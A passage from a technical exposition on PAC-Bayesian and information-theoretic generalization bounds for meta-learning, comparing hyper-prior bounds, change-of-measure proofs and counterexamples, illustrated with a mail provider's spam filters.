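Maurer's theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the task's data. One remedy is to split the samples and learn the prior from one part, but the provider has no messages from user 501 when it prepares the prior. Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, applied the prior-to-posterior scheme one level up, to distributions over priors. Before seeing any task, the designer fixes such a distribution, the *hyper-prior* $\mathcal P$. The meta-learner uses the training tasks to turn it into a *hyper-posterior* $\mathcal Q$. For a new task, one draws a prior $P$ from $\mathcal Q$, and the base learner combines it with the new samples to produce a posterior. The meta-parameter $U$ is now the prior $P$, and $\mathcal Q$ is its distribution given the data.

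Let $R(\mathcal Q)$ and $\hat R(\mathcal Q)$ be the new-task risk and the meta-training loss averaged over the draw of $P$, and let $Q_i$ be the posterior for training task $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all hyper-posteriors at once,

$$R(\mathcal Q)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{n\sqrt m}\Big)D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)+\frac1{n\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,D(Q_i\Vert P)+c(n,m,\delta),$$

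where $c$ is a known quantity that tends to zero as $n$ and $m$ grow. The term $D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)$ measures how far the tasks together have moved the meta-learner, and each $D(Q_i\Vert P)$ measures how far one task's data have moved its model from the shared prior. Pentina and Lampert obtain the bound in two steps, through the risk on fresh samples from the observed tasks.

Everything on the right-hand side is observable, so the meta-learner can minimize the bound. Pentina and Lampert do this for biased regularization, using a normal prior centred at the common vector $u$. Minimizing the bound gives a rule for choosing $u$, which earlier methods chose by hand, for instance as the average of the old users' weights.

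Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, explain that a hyper-posterior can lower $n$ divergences while adding only one. For the filters with 50 weights, suppose the typical filter has weights of size 1 and each user's weights differ from it by 0.2. With the prior's centre fixed at zero, the 500 users contribute roughly 25 each, or 12,500 in total. If we instead use a standard normal hyper-prior and a hyper-posterior that centres the prior on the typical filter, with a variance of 0.01 in each weight, this adds 115 once and reduces each user's contribution to 1.25, for a total of 740. In the standard bound that Zakerinia and Lampert give for the average risk over the training tasks, the allowance for the gap falls from 0.79 to 0.19.

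That figure applies only to the 500 existing users. For user 501, the provider must also account for having seen only 500 users. The 115 adds much more to this part of the bound because the denominator contains $n$ instead of $nm$.

### Tighter bounds and a closed form

In the bound of Pentina and Lampert the divergences enter directly, multiplied by factors such as $1/\sqrt m$. A divergence of 4 with 100 samples per task then adds 0.4. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, apply a single-task theorem to each task separately, which puts the divergences under a square root:

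$$R(\mathcal Q)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)+\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}D(Q_i\Vert P)+\log\frac{2nm}{\delta}}{2(m-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)+\log\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}} .$$

A divergence of 4 alone would add only about 0.14 under the root. The change matters most for neural networks, whose many weights make the divergences large. The older bound is valid for every posterior, but when Amit and Meir trained networks by minimizing it, its penalties were so much larger than the training loss that the networks learned almost nothing. Their own bound worked well as an objective.

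Amit and Meir's bound has a weakness of its own. The divergence $D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)$ appears in every task's term, where more tasks do nothing to reduce it. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *PACOH*, short for "PAC-optimal hyper-posterior", avoid this:

$$R(\mathcal Q)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{n\beta}\Big)D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)+\frac1{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}D(Q_i\Vert P)+C(\delta,\lambda,\beta).$$

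The designer picks the positive numbers $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in advance, commonly $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt m$, or $n$ and $m$. Unlike the earlier two bounds, this one covers unbounded losses, provided that large deviations are sufficiently rare, so it can be used for regression and for probabilistic models, whose usual loss, the negative log-likelihood, has no upper limit.

Their second contribution is a formula for the best hyper-posterior. Let the base learner be the Gibbs algorithm, which weights each model in the prior by $e^{-\beta L_S(W)}$. The training loss and the task's divergence then combine into the single quantity $-\frac1\beta\log Z_\beta(S,P)$, where $Z_\beta(S,P)=\mathbb E_{W\sim P}[e^{-\beta L_S(W)}]$ is large when models drawn from the prior tend to fit the data. No separate search for each task's posterior remains, and the hyper-posterior that minimizes the bound is

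$$\mathcal Q^*(P)\;\propto\;\mathcal P(P)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda}{n\beta+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\log Z_\beta(S_i,P)\Big).$$

A prior gains weight in the hyper-posterior if it suits many of the tasks, but the factor in front of the sum makes the gain slow. Suppose there are 20 tasks with 100 samples each, $\lambda=\sqrt{n}$ and $\beta=\sqrt m$, and two candidate priors have equal weight in the hyper-prior. If one leads by 5 in $\log Z_\beta$ on every task, which is large on a scale from $-10$ to 0, its hyper-posterior odds are only about nine to one. With 200 such tasks the odds exceed a thousand to one. *Privacy-Aware Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the formula to learn a shared prior for optimization problems that belong to different clients.

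The three bounds are closely related. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (Rezazadeh, 2022) derives the known types of bound from a single theorem. The theorem lets us choose one convex function to compare risk with loss at the task level and another at the environment level.

### Learning the learning algorithm

In all of these bounds, the base learner is a fixed rule that the meta-learner can influence only through the prior. This suits biased regularization but not methods that learn an optimizer or a *hypernetwork* (a network that outputs the weights of another). Pentina and Lampert use a prior to express one kind of learned representation, a linear subspace containing all the weight vectors, but this does not extend easily to a deep network of features.

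Zakerinia and colleagues therefore let the meta-learner output a distribution $\rho$ over learning algorithms, the *meta-posterior*. The designer fixes a *meta-prior* $\pi$ over the same algorithms, and a hyper-prior $\mathcal P(A)$ for each algorithm $A$. The meta-learner may then choose a separate hyper-posterior $\mathcal Q(A)$ for each. Given a task's data $S_i$, the algorithm returns a posterior $A(S_i)$ over models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$ and all choices of $\mathcal Q(A)$ at once,

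$$R(\rho)\le\hat R(\rho)+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{D(\rho\Vert\pi)+\log\frac{4\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}}_{\text{environment term}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{D(\rho\Vert\pi)+\mathbb E_{A\sim\rho}[C(A)]+\log\frac{8mn}{\delta}+1}{2mn}}}_{\text{task term}},$$

$$C(A)=D\big(\mathcal Q(A)\Vert\mathcal P(A)\big)+\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q(A)}\sum_{i=1}^nD\big(A(S_i)\Vert P\big).$$

The environment term comes from Maurer's bound, with each task counted as one sample. It depends on how far the training tasks moved the choice of algorithm, and more samples per task do not reduce it. The task term bounds the gap between the training loss and the true risk on the observed tasks. Its largest part is usually the sum over tasks. Because this sum grows with $n$ as fast as the denominator does, its contribution vanishes only with more samples per task.

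For a numerical example, take $\delta=0.05$, $D(\rho\Vert\pi)=2$, a hyper-posterior divergence of 3 and a divergence of 4 for each task. With $n=20$ and $m=100$ the environment term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2+5.88}{40}}\approx0.44,\quad\text{and the task term is}\quad\sqrt{\frac{2+3+80+12.68+1}{4000}}\approx0.16 .$$

The table repeats the calculation with ten times as much data, first as more tasks and then as more samples per task.

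| Tasks $n$ | Samples per task $m$ | Environment term | Task term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

Reaching 20,000 samples by adding new tasks halves the sum, while reaching the same total by adding samples to the old tasks cuts it by less than a fifth. Even this overstates the benefit of the extra samples, since a posterior usually moves further from its prior when it has more data. With 20 tasks, the environment term would be 0.38 even for a meta-learner that ignored its data. Someone who wants a useful guarantee for new tasks should therefore collect more tasks first, at least until the environment term is no larger than the task term.

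The size of the bound also depends on which divergence grows. Raising the hyper-posterior divergence from 3 to 30 increases the task term from 0.16 to 0.18, while raising $D(\rho\Vert\pi)$ from 2 to 30 increases the environment term from 0.44 to 0.95. We can't exploit this difference by putting all the learning into the hyper-posterior, because in this theorem the hyper-posterior measures how similar the training tasks' posteriors are, and only the algorithm carries over to a new task. If the algorithm uses a learned prior, learning that prior contributes to $D(\rho\Vert\pi)$.

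The older setting is a special case in which each algorithm is the same rule with a different prior, so all four bounds can be compared on the same inputs: $m=100$, $\delta=0.05$, a divergence of 3 for the distribution over priors, and a divergence of 4 for each task. Each figure is the amount a bound adds to the meta-training loss.

| Bound | $n=20$ | $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentina and Lampert | 1.97 | 0.90 |
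| Amit and Meir | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Rothfuss and colleagues, $\lambda=\sqrt n$, $\beta=\sqrt m$ | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| Rothfuss and colleagues, $\lambda=n$, $\beta=m$ | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Zakerinia and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Rothfuss and colleagues write that their bound is much tighter than Amit and Meir's in most practical cases. That does not hold for these inputs, which are modest. With 1,000 tasks and a hyper-posterior divergence of 100, their bound with $\lambda=n$ and $\beta=m$ adds 0.49, while Amit and Meir's adds 1.01. Divergences of that size are normal when the prior covers thousands of network weights.

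Learning an algorithm also allows freedom that learning a prior does not. In earlier work on neural networks, training started at the mean of the prior, and the penalty pulled the weights towards that same point. The theory gives no reason to use one point for both. Zakerinia and colleagues let the meta-learner choose the two points separately, which lowered the error on new tasks in one of their two benchmarks and made no difference in the other.

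### The charge against information-theoretic bounds

Zakerinia and colleagues object that information-theoretic bounds for meta-learning typically hold in expectation rather than with high probability over the training tasks, and that they are harder to compute. They add that the priors in those bounds depend on the unknown distribution, whereas a hyper-posterior lets the meta-learner choose a prior from its data.

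This is a fair description of Jose and Simeone's main bounds, which the provider could not calculate without knowing the environment. The bound for noisy gradient steps is a partial exception, because anyone who knows the cap on the gradient can calculate it before seeing any data. But this also means it has the same value for every training set, so it is no tighter when the provider's users happen to be alike.

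The PAC-Bayesian advantage has a cost besides the wider margin, because the designer has to choose the prior or hyper-prior without knowing the distribution.

### A badly chosen hyper-prior

Meta-learning replaces the guess about a prior with a guess about a hyper-prior. A bad guess loosens the bound but never invalidates it, because the theorems hold for any hyper-prior the designer fixes in advance. How loose the bound becomes depends mostly on the hyper-prior's width. In the earlier example of 50-weight filters and 500 users, the meta-learner centres the prior on the typical filter. For that example, the table gives the environment term for two hyper-priors centred at zero, when the typical filter's weights have size 1 and when they have size 10.

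| | Typical weights of size 1 | Typical weights of size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-prior variance 1 | 0.35 | 1.61 |
| Hyper-prior variance 100 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

A wide hyper-prior is safer than a narrow one because it is never much worse than a well-placed narrow one and can be far better than a badly placed one. The divergence grows with the square of the distance between the centers of the hyper-prior and hyper-posterior, measured in units of the hyper-prior's width, but only with the logarithm of the width itself. Pentina and Lampert saw a similar effect in their experiments, where a hyper-prior with variance 10 adapted faster than one with variance 1, which needed many tasks to adapt.

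They suggest choosing the hyper-prior by model selection. The guarantee still holds if the designer lists, say, ten candidates in advance and applies the bound to each with a failure probability of $\delta/10$. This adds $\log 10\approx2.3$ to the numerators. In the example with 20 tasks, the environment term rises from 0.44 to 0.50.

Rothfuss and colleagues see the hyper-prior as useful in its own right because it keeps the meta-learner from overfitting when there are few tasks. In their experiments, a comparable method without a hyper-prior overfitted when it had fewer than about 100 tasks.

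### Randomized models

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) explains that PAC-Bayesian theory mainly concerns the risk of predictors that draw a model at random from the posterior. Most people want to deploy a single model, which the bounds do not cover directly, because a posterior that puts all its probability on one weight vector has infinite divergence from any Gaussian prior. This is the PAC-Bayesian counterpart of the infinite mutual information of deterministic learners.

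For linear classifiers, the problem has a simple solution. Suppose the posterior is a normal distribution and the provider deploys the filter at its mean. Whenever that filter misclassifies a message, at least half of the filters drawn from the posterior misclassify it too, because the distribution is symmetric about the mean. The error of the single filter is therefore at most twice the average error of the random ones. Pentina and Lampert also use this fact for new tasks, where the prior is itself drawn at random from the hyper-posterior. The two draws combined still give a normal distribution in their setting, so the same factor of two applies.

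Doubling the bound matters when it is already loose. If the filters have a meta-training loss of 0.05 and the bound adds 0.29, as in the example with 200 tasks, the error of randomized filters is guaranteed to be at most 0.34. For the single filter at the mean, the guarantee is 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 error of random guessing. The argument also fails for neural networks, because averaging the weights of many networks can produce one that disagrees with the majority of them. The provider can instead deploy the randomized network itself or a majority vote over many draws, though the factor of two still applies to the vote.

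## Why one bound is an average and the other holds with high probability

Researchers who work on both information-theoretic and PAC-Bayesian bounds see less difference between them than those who work on only one. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds*, find "more similarities than differences" in the tools and results, and attribute the remaining discrepancy mainly to motivation and framing. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, derive both average and high-probability bounds from a single inequality that Tong Zhang published in 2006. Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derive both from a different inequality. On this view, there is one method, and its users differ in what they average over and when. That is right for the basic bounds but less so for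 some of the sharper average bounds, which have no high-probability counterpart.

### Change of measure

Generalization is easy to prove for a filter fixed in advance and hard for one that the learner picked by looking at the data. The method carries a statement from the easy case over to the hard one and adds a charge for the transfer. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]\;\le\;D(P\Vert Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[e^{f(x)}\big].$$

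This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. We can prove it by writing the expectation under $Q$ as an expectation under $P$ with the weight $Q(x)/P(x)$, which gives $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[e^{f(x)}]\ge\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[e^{f(x)-\log(P(x)/Q(x))}]$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and taking logarithms finishes the proof.

Let $g(W,S)=L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)$ be a model's generalization gap on one task, and take $f=\lambda g$ for some $\lambda>0$. If the loss is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, every model $w$ fixed before $S$ is drawn satisfies $\mathbb{E}_S[e^{\lambda g(w,S)}]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2m)}$.

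For the average bound, let $P$ be the joint distribution of model and data, and let $Q$ be the distribution they would have if they were independent. The divergence between the two is the mutual information. Under $Q$ the model has nothing to do with the data, so the sub-Gaussian estimate applies, and

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[g(W,S)]\;\le\;I(W;S)+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2m}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2m\,I(W;S)}/\sigma$ gives the bound of Xu and Raginsky. The proof averages over data sets from the start, because the joint distribution covers every data set the learner might have received.

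For the high-probability bound, hold the data set fixed and compare distributions over models only. Let $P_{W\mid S}$ be the posterior and $Q$ a prior chosen before the data. Then

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P_{W\mid S}}[g(W,S)]\;\le\;D(P_{W\mid S}\Vert Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\big[e^{\lambda g(W,S)}\big].$$

The last expectation depends on the data and is large when the data are unrepresentative. But its mean over data sets is at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2m)}$, because the prior does not depend on the data and one can average over the data first. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

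$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P_{W\mid S}}[g(W,S)]\;\le\;\frac{D(P_{W\mid S}\Vert Q)+\log\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2m}.$$

We applied Markov's inequality to a quantity that does not involve the posterior, so the result holds for all posteriors at once. Markov's inequality introduces a factor of $1/\delta$, but this factor multiplies an exponential, so taking the logarithm reduces it to an additive $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

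A learner that picks one of eight filters has a divergence of $\log8$ from the uniform prior whichever filter it picks, so the designer can compute the best $\lambda$ before seeing the data. With 20 messages and $\delta=0.05$, the high-probability bound is 0.36, compared with 0.23 for the bound on the average. Usually the divergence depends on the data, so the best $\lambda$ does too, but the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be fixed in advance. Banerjee and Montúfar point to two published results that are wrong because they optimize $\lambda$ without correcting for this dependence. One remedy is to list candidate values in advance and divide $\delta$ among them. Maurer's theorem has no $\lambda$ but has $2\sqrt m$ inside the logarithm, so it gives 0.43 for the same learner.

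Banerjee and Montúfar start one step earlier, with an inequality that contains both bounds. For a sub-Gaussian loss it says that the quantity

$$X_S=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P_{W\mid S}}[g(W,S)]-D(P_{W\mid S}\Vert Q)-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2m}\qquad\text{satisfies}\qquad\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{X_S}\big]\le1 .$$

Jensen's inequality then gives $\mathbb{E}_S[X_S]\le0$, which is a bound in expectation. Markov's inequality instead gives $X_S\le\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is a PAC-Bayesian bound. The proofs differ only in this last step.

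One can also apply Markov's inequality before averaging over the posterior. This gives what Hellström and colleagues call a single-draw bound, which covers the provider's one data set and the one model drawn from the posterior. It replaces the divergence with $\log\big(P_{W\mid S}(W)/Q(W)\big)$ for that model. This is arguably the most relevant guarantee for someone who trains a network once and deploys it. But it holds for one learning algorithm at a time, so a provider can't search for the posterior with the smallest bound and keep the guarantee.

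The same steps work when the samples are whole tasks instead of messages, with $U$ in place of $W$ and $n$ in place of $m$. They lead to the environment-level term of Jose and Simeone in the average case and to the environment terms of the PAC-Bayesian bounds in the high-probability case. For the provider that uses split data and picks $U$ from eight candidate vectors, the gap for its 500 users is at most 0.046 on average and at most 0.071 with probability 0.95.

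### The prior nobody knows

Jensen's inequality gives a bound that contains the average divergence $\mathbb{E}_S\,D(P_{W\mid S}\Vert Q)$. By the identity that Xu and Raginsky use, this average equals the mutual information $I(W;S)$ plus $D(P_W\Vert Q)$, where $P_W$ is the learner's output distribution averaged over $S$. The second term is zero only when $Q = P_W$, which Banerjee and Montúfar call the oracle prior.

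The oracle prior is legitimate in a PAC-Bayesian theorem because it depends on the unknown distribution behind the sample but not on the sample itself. For the user whose junk is so easy to recognize that the same one of eight filters wins on 99% of samples, a uniform prior gives an average divergence of 2.08. Information about the data accounts for 0.08 of this, and the other 2.00 comes from not knowing which filter usually wins.

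The oracle prior is also best only on average. For this user it gives a divergence of 0.01 on the 99% of samples where the usual filter wins, but 6.55 on the other 1%, where the uniform prior would give 2.08. A bound in expectation hides this difference because it averages over samples.

To see how much of the missing knowledge other users' data can replace, average the divergence over both the users and their samples, with one prior $Q$ for everybody:

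$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,S}\,D(P_{W\mid S}\Vert Q)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\,I_\mu(W;S)+I(W;\mu)+D(\bar P_W\Vert Q).$$

Here $\bar P_W$ is the distribution of fitted models across the whole environment, and $I(W;\mu)$ measures how much information a fitted model contains about the task it was fitted to. In the earlier example, the base learner predicts a user's average reply time from 20 replies and adds normal noise with variance 0.01, and the users' mean reply times are normal with variance 1. The first term is then 0.90 and the second is 1.44. If the designer's prior has the right width but is centred 3 away from the population mean, the third term is 4.25.

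A hyper-posterior can remove most of the 4.25, because 500 users are enough to locate the population mean, and doing so adds to the bound only once, through $D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)$. It can't remove the 1.44, because the meta-learner must choose a prior for user 501 before knowing anything about that user. Jose and Simeone's task-level term contains only the 0.90, as if each new user came with their own oracle prior. So their bound is smaller partly because it uses a prior that even a perfect meta-learner could not have.

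### A small average with a bad tail

A learner whose generalization gap is 0.5 on 2% of data sets and zero on the others has an average gap of 0.01. For example, a learner could receive 1,000 labeled messages and normally return a default filter. On 2% of data sets, say those in which the first message arrived during a particular half-hour of the day, it instead searches a family of filters with 1,010 on-off switches, where every setting guesses at random. With so many settings, one will almost certainly label all 1,000 messages correctly, and the learner returns it. The training error is then 0 and the true error is 50%.

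The mutual information of this learner is at most 14.1 nats, which gives a Xu and Raginsky bound of 0.084. This correctly bounds the average gap of 0.01, but it is the same for good and bad draws. If the prior instead puts half its weight on the default filter and spreads the other half equally over the switch settings, Maurer's theorem with $\delta=0.01$ bounds the gap by 0.07 when the learner returns the default filter and by 0.60 when it has searched. The provider can tell from this bound that something is wrong with its filter, because the divergence is calculated for the data set it has.

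### What it costs to convert an average

A bound in expectation is often easier to prove, and Markov's inequality can convert it into a bound that holds with high probability, but only for non-negative quantities. A bound on the average signed gap is therefore not enough, since gaps of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ can cancel. The conversion requires a bound on the average absolute or squared gap.

Chu and Raginsky prove that, for a $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian loss,

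$$\mathbb{E}\,|g(W,S)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{24\sigma^2}{m}\,\big(I(W;S)+4\big)} .$$

The 4 does not go away when the learner ignores its data, and they point out that some such term is unavoidable. A filter that guesses at random has a signed gap of zero on average, but its error rate on 20 messages still differs from 50% by about 0.09 on average. For the squared gap, Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, quote known bounds of the form $\mathbb{E}[g(W,S)^2]\le(I(W;S)+c)/m$ for a constant $c$, which can be 0.35 if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

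$$|g(W,S)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)+c}{\delta\,m}} .$$

The bound now has a factor of $1/\delta$ where the direct derivation has $\log(1/\delta)$. The table shows the difference for the provider that chooses $U$ from eight vectors using 500 users, with tasks in place of samples.

| Allowed failure probability $\delta$ | Direct bound | Average squared gap, converted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
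| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 2.20 |

Lowering the failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 barely changes the direct bound but makes the converted one vacuous. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reserve the term "high-probability" for guarantees that depend only logarithmically on the failure probability, so the bounds in the right-hand column do not qualify by their definition.

Any bound that uses only the mutual information must deteriorate roughly like $1/\sqrt\delta$, so a better proof cannot remove this dependence. If mutual information could appear next to $\log(1/\delta)$ in a bound like $\sqrt{(I(W;S)+\log(1/\delta))/(2m)}$, the learner with the switches would have a gap of at most 0.10 with probability 0.99, but its gap is 0.5 on 2% of draws. Using more messages does not fix the formula, because if the number of switches grows along with $m$, the information per message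 stays at about 0.014 and the formula never gives a value below 0.08. Multiplying the formula by a larger constant doesn't help either, since one can make the bad draws rarer, which lowers the information but leaves the gap on those draws at 0.5. PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid this problem because they contain the divergence for the actual data set, which is very large on exactly the bad draws.

### Information in single examples

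The claim that the two families are one method does not fully hold for the finer bounds. An average bound for one task can use the information about each sample separately, as in $\frac1m\sum_j\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_j)}$, just as Jose and Simeone use the information about each task. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that no PAC-Bayesian bound can have such single-sample terms.

In a small case of their counterexample, the data are the eight strings of three bits, all equally likely, and the learner receives two of them. The learner divides the eight strings into four pairs. It chooses the division at random from those that pair its two training strings, or from all divisions if the two strings are the same. The loss on a string is 1 if that string and its partner together contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

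Suppose the learner receives 000 and 011 and returns the pairs 000–011, 101–001, 110–010 and 100–111. These pairs contain two, three, three and four ones, so their losses are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The training loss is 0, the risk is 0.5, and the gap is $+0.5$. If the training strings had been 101 and 001, the same pairing would have had a training loss of 1 and a gap of $-0.5$.

Given only the sorting, all eight strings are still equally likely to be the first training string, so $I(W;Z_1)=0$. The same holds for the second string, so the single-sample bound is zero. But anyone who also knows one training string can read off the other from the sorting, so the sorting contains a great deal of information about the data set as a whole.

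The general construction uses longer strings and larger groups, and works for any training set whose size is a power of two. The average gap is exactly zero, so the single-sample bound on the average holds, but with probability at least one half the absolute gap is at least 0.25. All single-sample information terms are zero here, so no bound on the squared gap, and no PAC-Bayesian or single-draw bound, can use those terms alone. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance does not help, since the output is independent of each individual sample. The construction does not contradict the ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound, because the divergence for the whole data set is at least $m-1$ on almost every draw.

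The example also applies to meta-learning. Let each task be a single string, so all its samples are identical. Let $U$ be the sorting, and let the base learner return $U$ unchanged. There is no task-level error, and the bound with individual tasks is zero because $I(U;S_i)=0$ for every task. Still, the provider's meta-training loss is typically wrong by about 0.5.

Two samples at a time are enough. For a loss between 0 and 1, Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that

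$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(W,S)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac1m+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{j\ne k}\sqrt{2\,I(W;Z_j,Z_k)} .$$

The gap is the average of $m$ deviations, one for each sample, so its square is made up of products of two deviations. If the deviations are unrelated, the products of different deviations average out, and the squared gap is of order $1/m$. In the counterexample, all training samples have the same loss, so the deviations move together and the products don't average out. This dependence shows up only in information about pairs. Markov's inequality gives a PAC-Bayesian bound, but with the penalty in the table's right-hand column.

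The doubled data sets of Steinke and Zakynthinou do not always avoid the problem. If the observer sees the sorting and only one sample with its twin, they cannot tell which of the two the learner trained on, and the information is again zero. If the observer sees the whole doubled data set, they can check every possible selection to find the one that forms a group in the sorting. In that case, Harutyunyan and colleagues bound the squared gap with single coin flips.

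Using larger blocks does not restore the logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$ at the average bound's rate. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) divides the data into blocks and adds up the divergences for the blocks (MAC stands for "mean approximately correct"). In one example, a learner returns the average of normally distributed numbers, with a squared error capped at 1. With 20 numbers, the divergence for the whole data set is infinite for every prior. With four blocks of five, the best prior gives a total divergence of 0.58, and the bound on the average gap is 0.12. The paper also proves that no general high-probability bound of this type can have both a $\log(1/\delta)$ dependence and a rate faster than $1/\log m$ wherever the average bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. For a million samples, ignoring constants, $1/\log m$ is about 0.07 and $1/\sqrt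 m$ is 0.001.

As Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge, the counterexample is contrived. The learner is designed to capture only information about combinations of samples, and its training loss is often higher than its risk, which is rare in practice. If the training loss never exceeds the risk, the average gap equals the average absolute gap, and the single-sample bounds carry over to the absolute gap. This condition is reasonable for joint training, where the meta-learner scores the base learner on the samples it was fitted to. It is less reasonable for split data, because a validation loss can be above or below the risk, so positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average.

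### Information-theoretic bounds with high probability

Both traditions include average and high-probability bounds. Banerjee and Montúfar give a PAC-Bayesian version of the CMI bound for a single task. Hellström and Durisi give one for meta-learning in *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (2022), using the doubled set of tasks and samples. They needed this version to compare their results with classical theorems, which mostly hold with high probability.

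Their bound looks at the losses rather than the parameters, so a deterministic meta-learner with a continuous output causes no trouble. Let $\tilde Z$, $A$ and $B$ again be the doubled data set, the coins for tasks and the coins for samples. Write $R_{\text{twin}}$ for the average loss on the test samples of the tasks that the coins did not select, after the base learner has trained on those tasks' training samples. If the order of tasks and samples makes no difference to the learners, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $\tilde Z$, $A$ and $B$,

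$$\big|R_{\text{twin}}-\hat R\big|\;\le\;2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{env}}+\log\frac{m\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}}\;+\;2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{task}}+\log\frac{\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}} .$$

Both divergences compare the distribution of certain losses, given the actual coin flips, with the average of that distribution over the coins. $D_{\text{env}}$ uses the training losses on both selected and unselected tasks and averages over $A$. It is small if the distribution of these losses depends little on which tasks the meta-learner used. $D_{\text{task}}$ uses the losses on all the samples of one unselected task and averages over the coins that split those samples. Averaged over all draws, each divergence becomes a conditional mutual information, like the terms in the bound of Rezazadeh and colleagues.

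The proof is the derivation above, carried out once for tasks and once for samples. At each level Hellström and Durisi apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the squared difference of the losses, with the average over the coins as the prior, and then Markov's inequality to the exponential. This prior is legitimate because it does not depend on how the coins fell. (They also prove a version that controls the whole gap in one step.)

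Hellström and Durisi derive the formula from a more general inequality, and the simplification makes the bound much looser. For 500 users with 20 messages each and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 1.72 even if both divergences are zero, while the general inequality gives 0.24.

Even the general version is not a certificate, because the provider can't compute it from its training data alone. The prior is an average over ways of selecting from $\tilde Z$, and the learner never sees three quarters of $\tilde Z$. To evaluate the divergences, the provider would need 30,000 more labeled messages, some from its own users and the rest from 500 new ones. It would also need to know how the losses change under other coin flips. The bound would then cover the loss on those 500 new users, and extending it to the whole environment would add a further sampling error.

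With that much extra data, the provider would not need the theorem. It could train the base learner on 20 messages from each of the 500 new users, measure the error on that user's other 20, and average the errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the new-task risk is at most 0.055 above this average with probability 0.95, and the provider would not have to calculate a divergence.

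## Computing the bounds from data

The mail provider needs every quantity on the right-hand side of a bound to compute its value. It can get all of them for a PAC-Bayesian bound, so the result is a guarantee. Most information-theoretic bounds contain averages over training sets that the provider never sees. It can only estimate these averages, and if an estimate is too low, the computed bound may fall below the true gap.

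| Bound | What the provider needs besides its own data | Training runs | The number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Many complete training sets from the same environment | One per training set | an estimate |
| CMI, for parameters or for losses | 30,000 more labeled messages, most of them from 500 new users | Many, with different coin flips | an estimate |
| Noisy training, capped gradients | A proof of the cap | None | a guarantee for the average gap |
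| Noisy training, measured gradients | Nothing | One, with extra simulation | an estimate |
| PAC-Bayesian | A hyper-prior fixed in advance | One | a guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ |

### Estimating information

Each run of the meta-learner produces one $U$ from one training set, so it gives a single observation of the pair whose mutual information the provider wants. If $U$ has 50 weights and the provider sorts each weight's value into ten ranges, there are $10^{50}$ possible outcomes. Almost every run would give a different outcome, so the provider could not tell from counts how $U$ depends on the data. Better estimators exist, but they still need many training sets from the same environment.

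Chen and colleagues also find mutual information hard to estimate. Replacing it with the average divergence from a fixed prior does not solve the problem, because the bound requires the average over all data sets and the provider can calculate the divergence only for its own.

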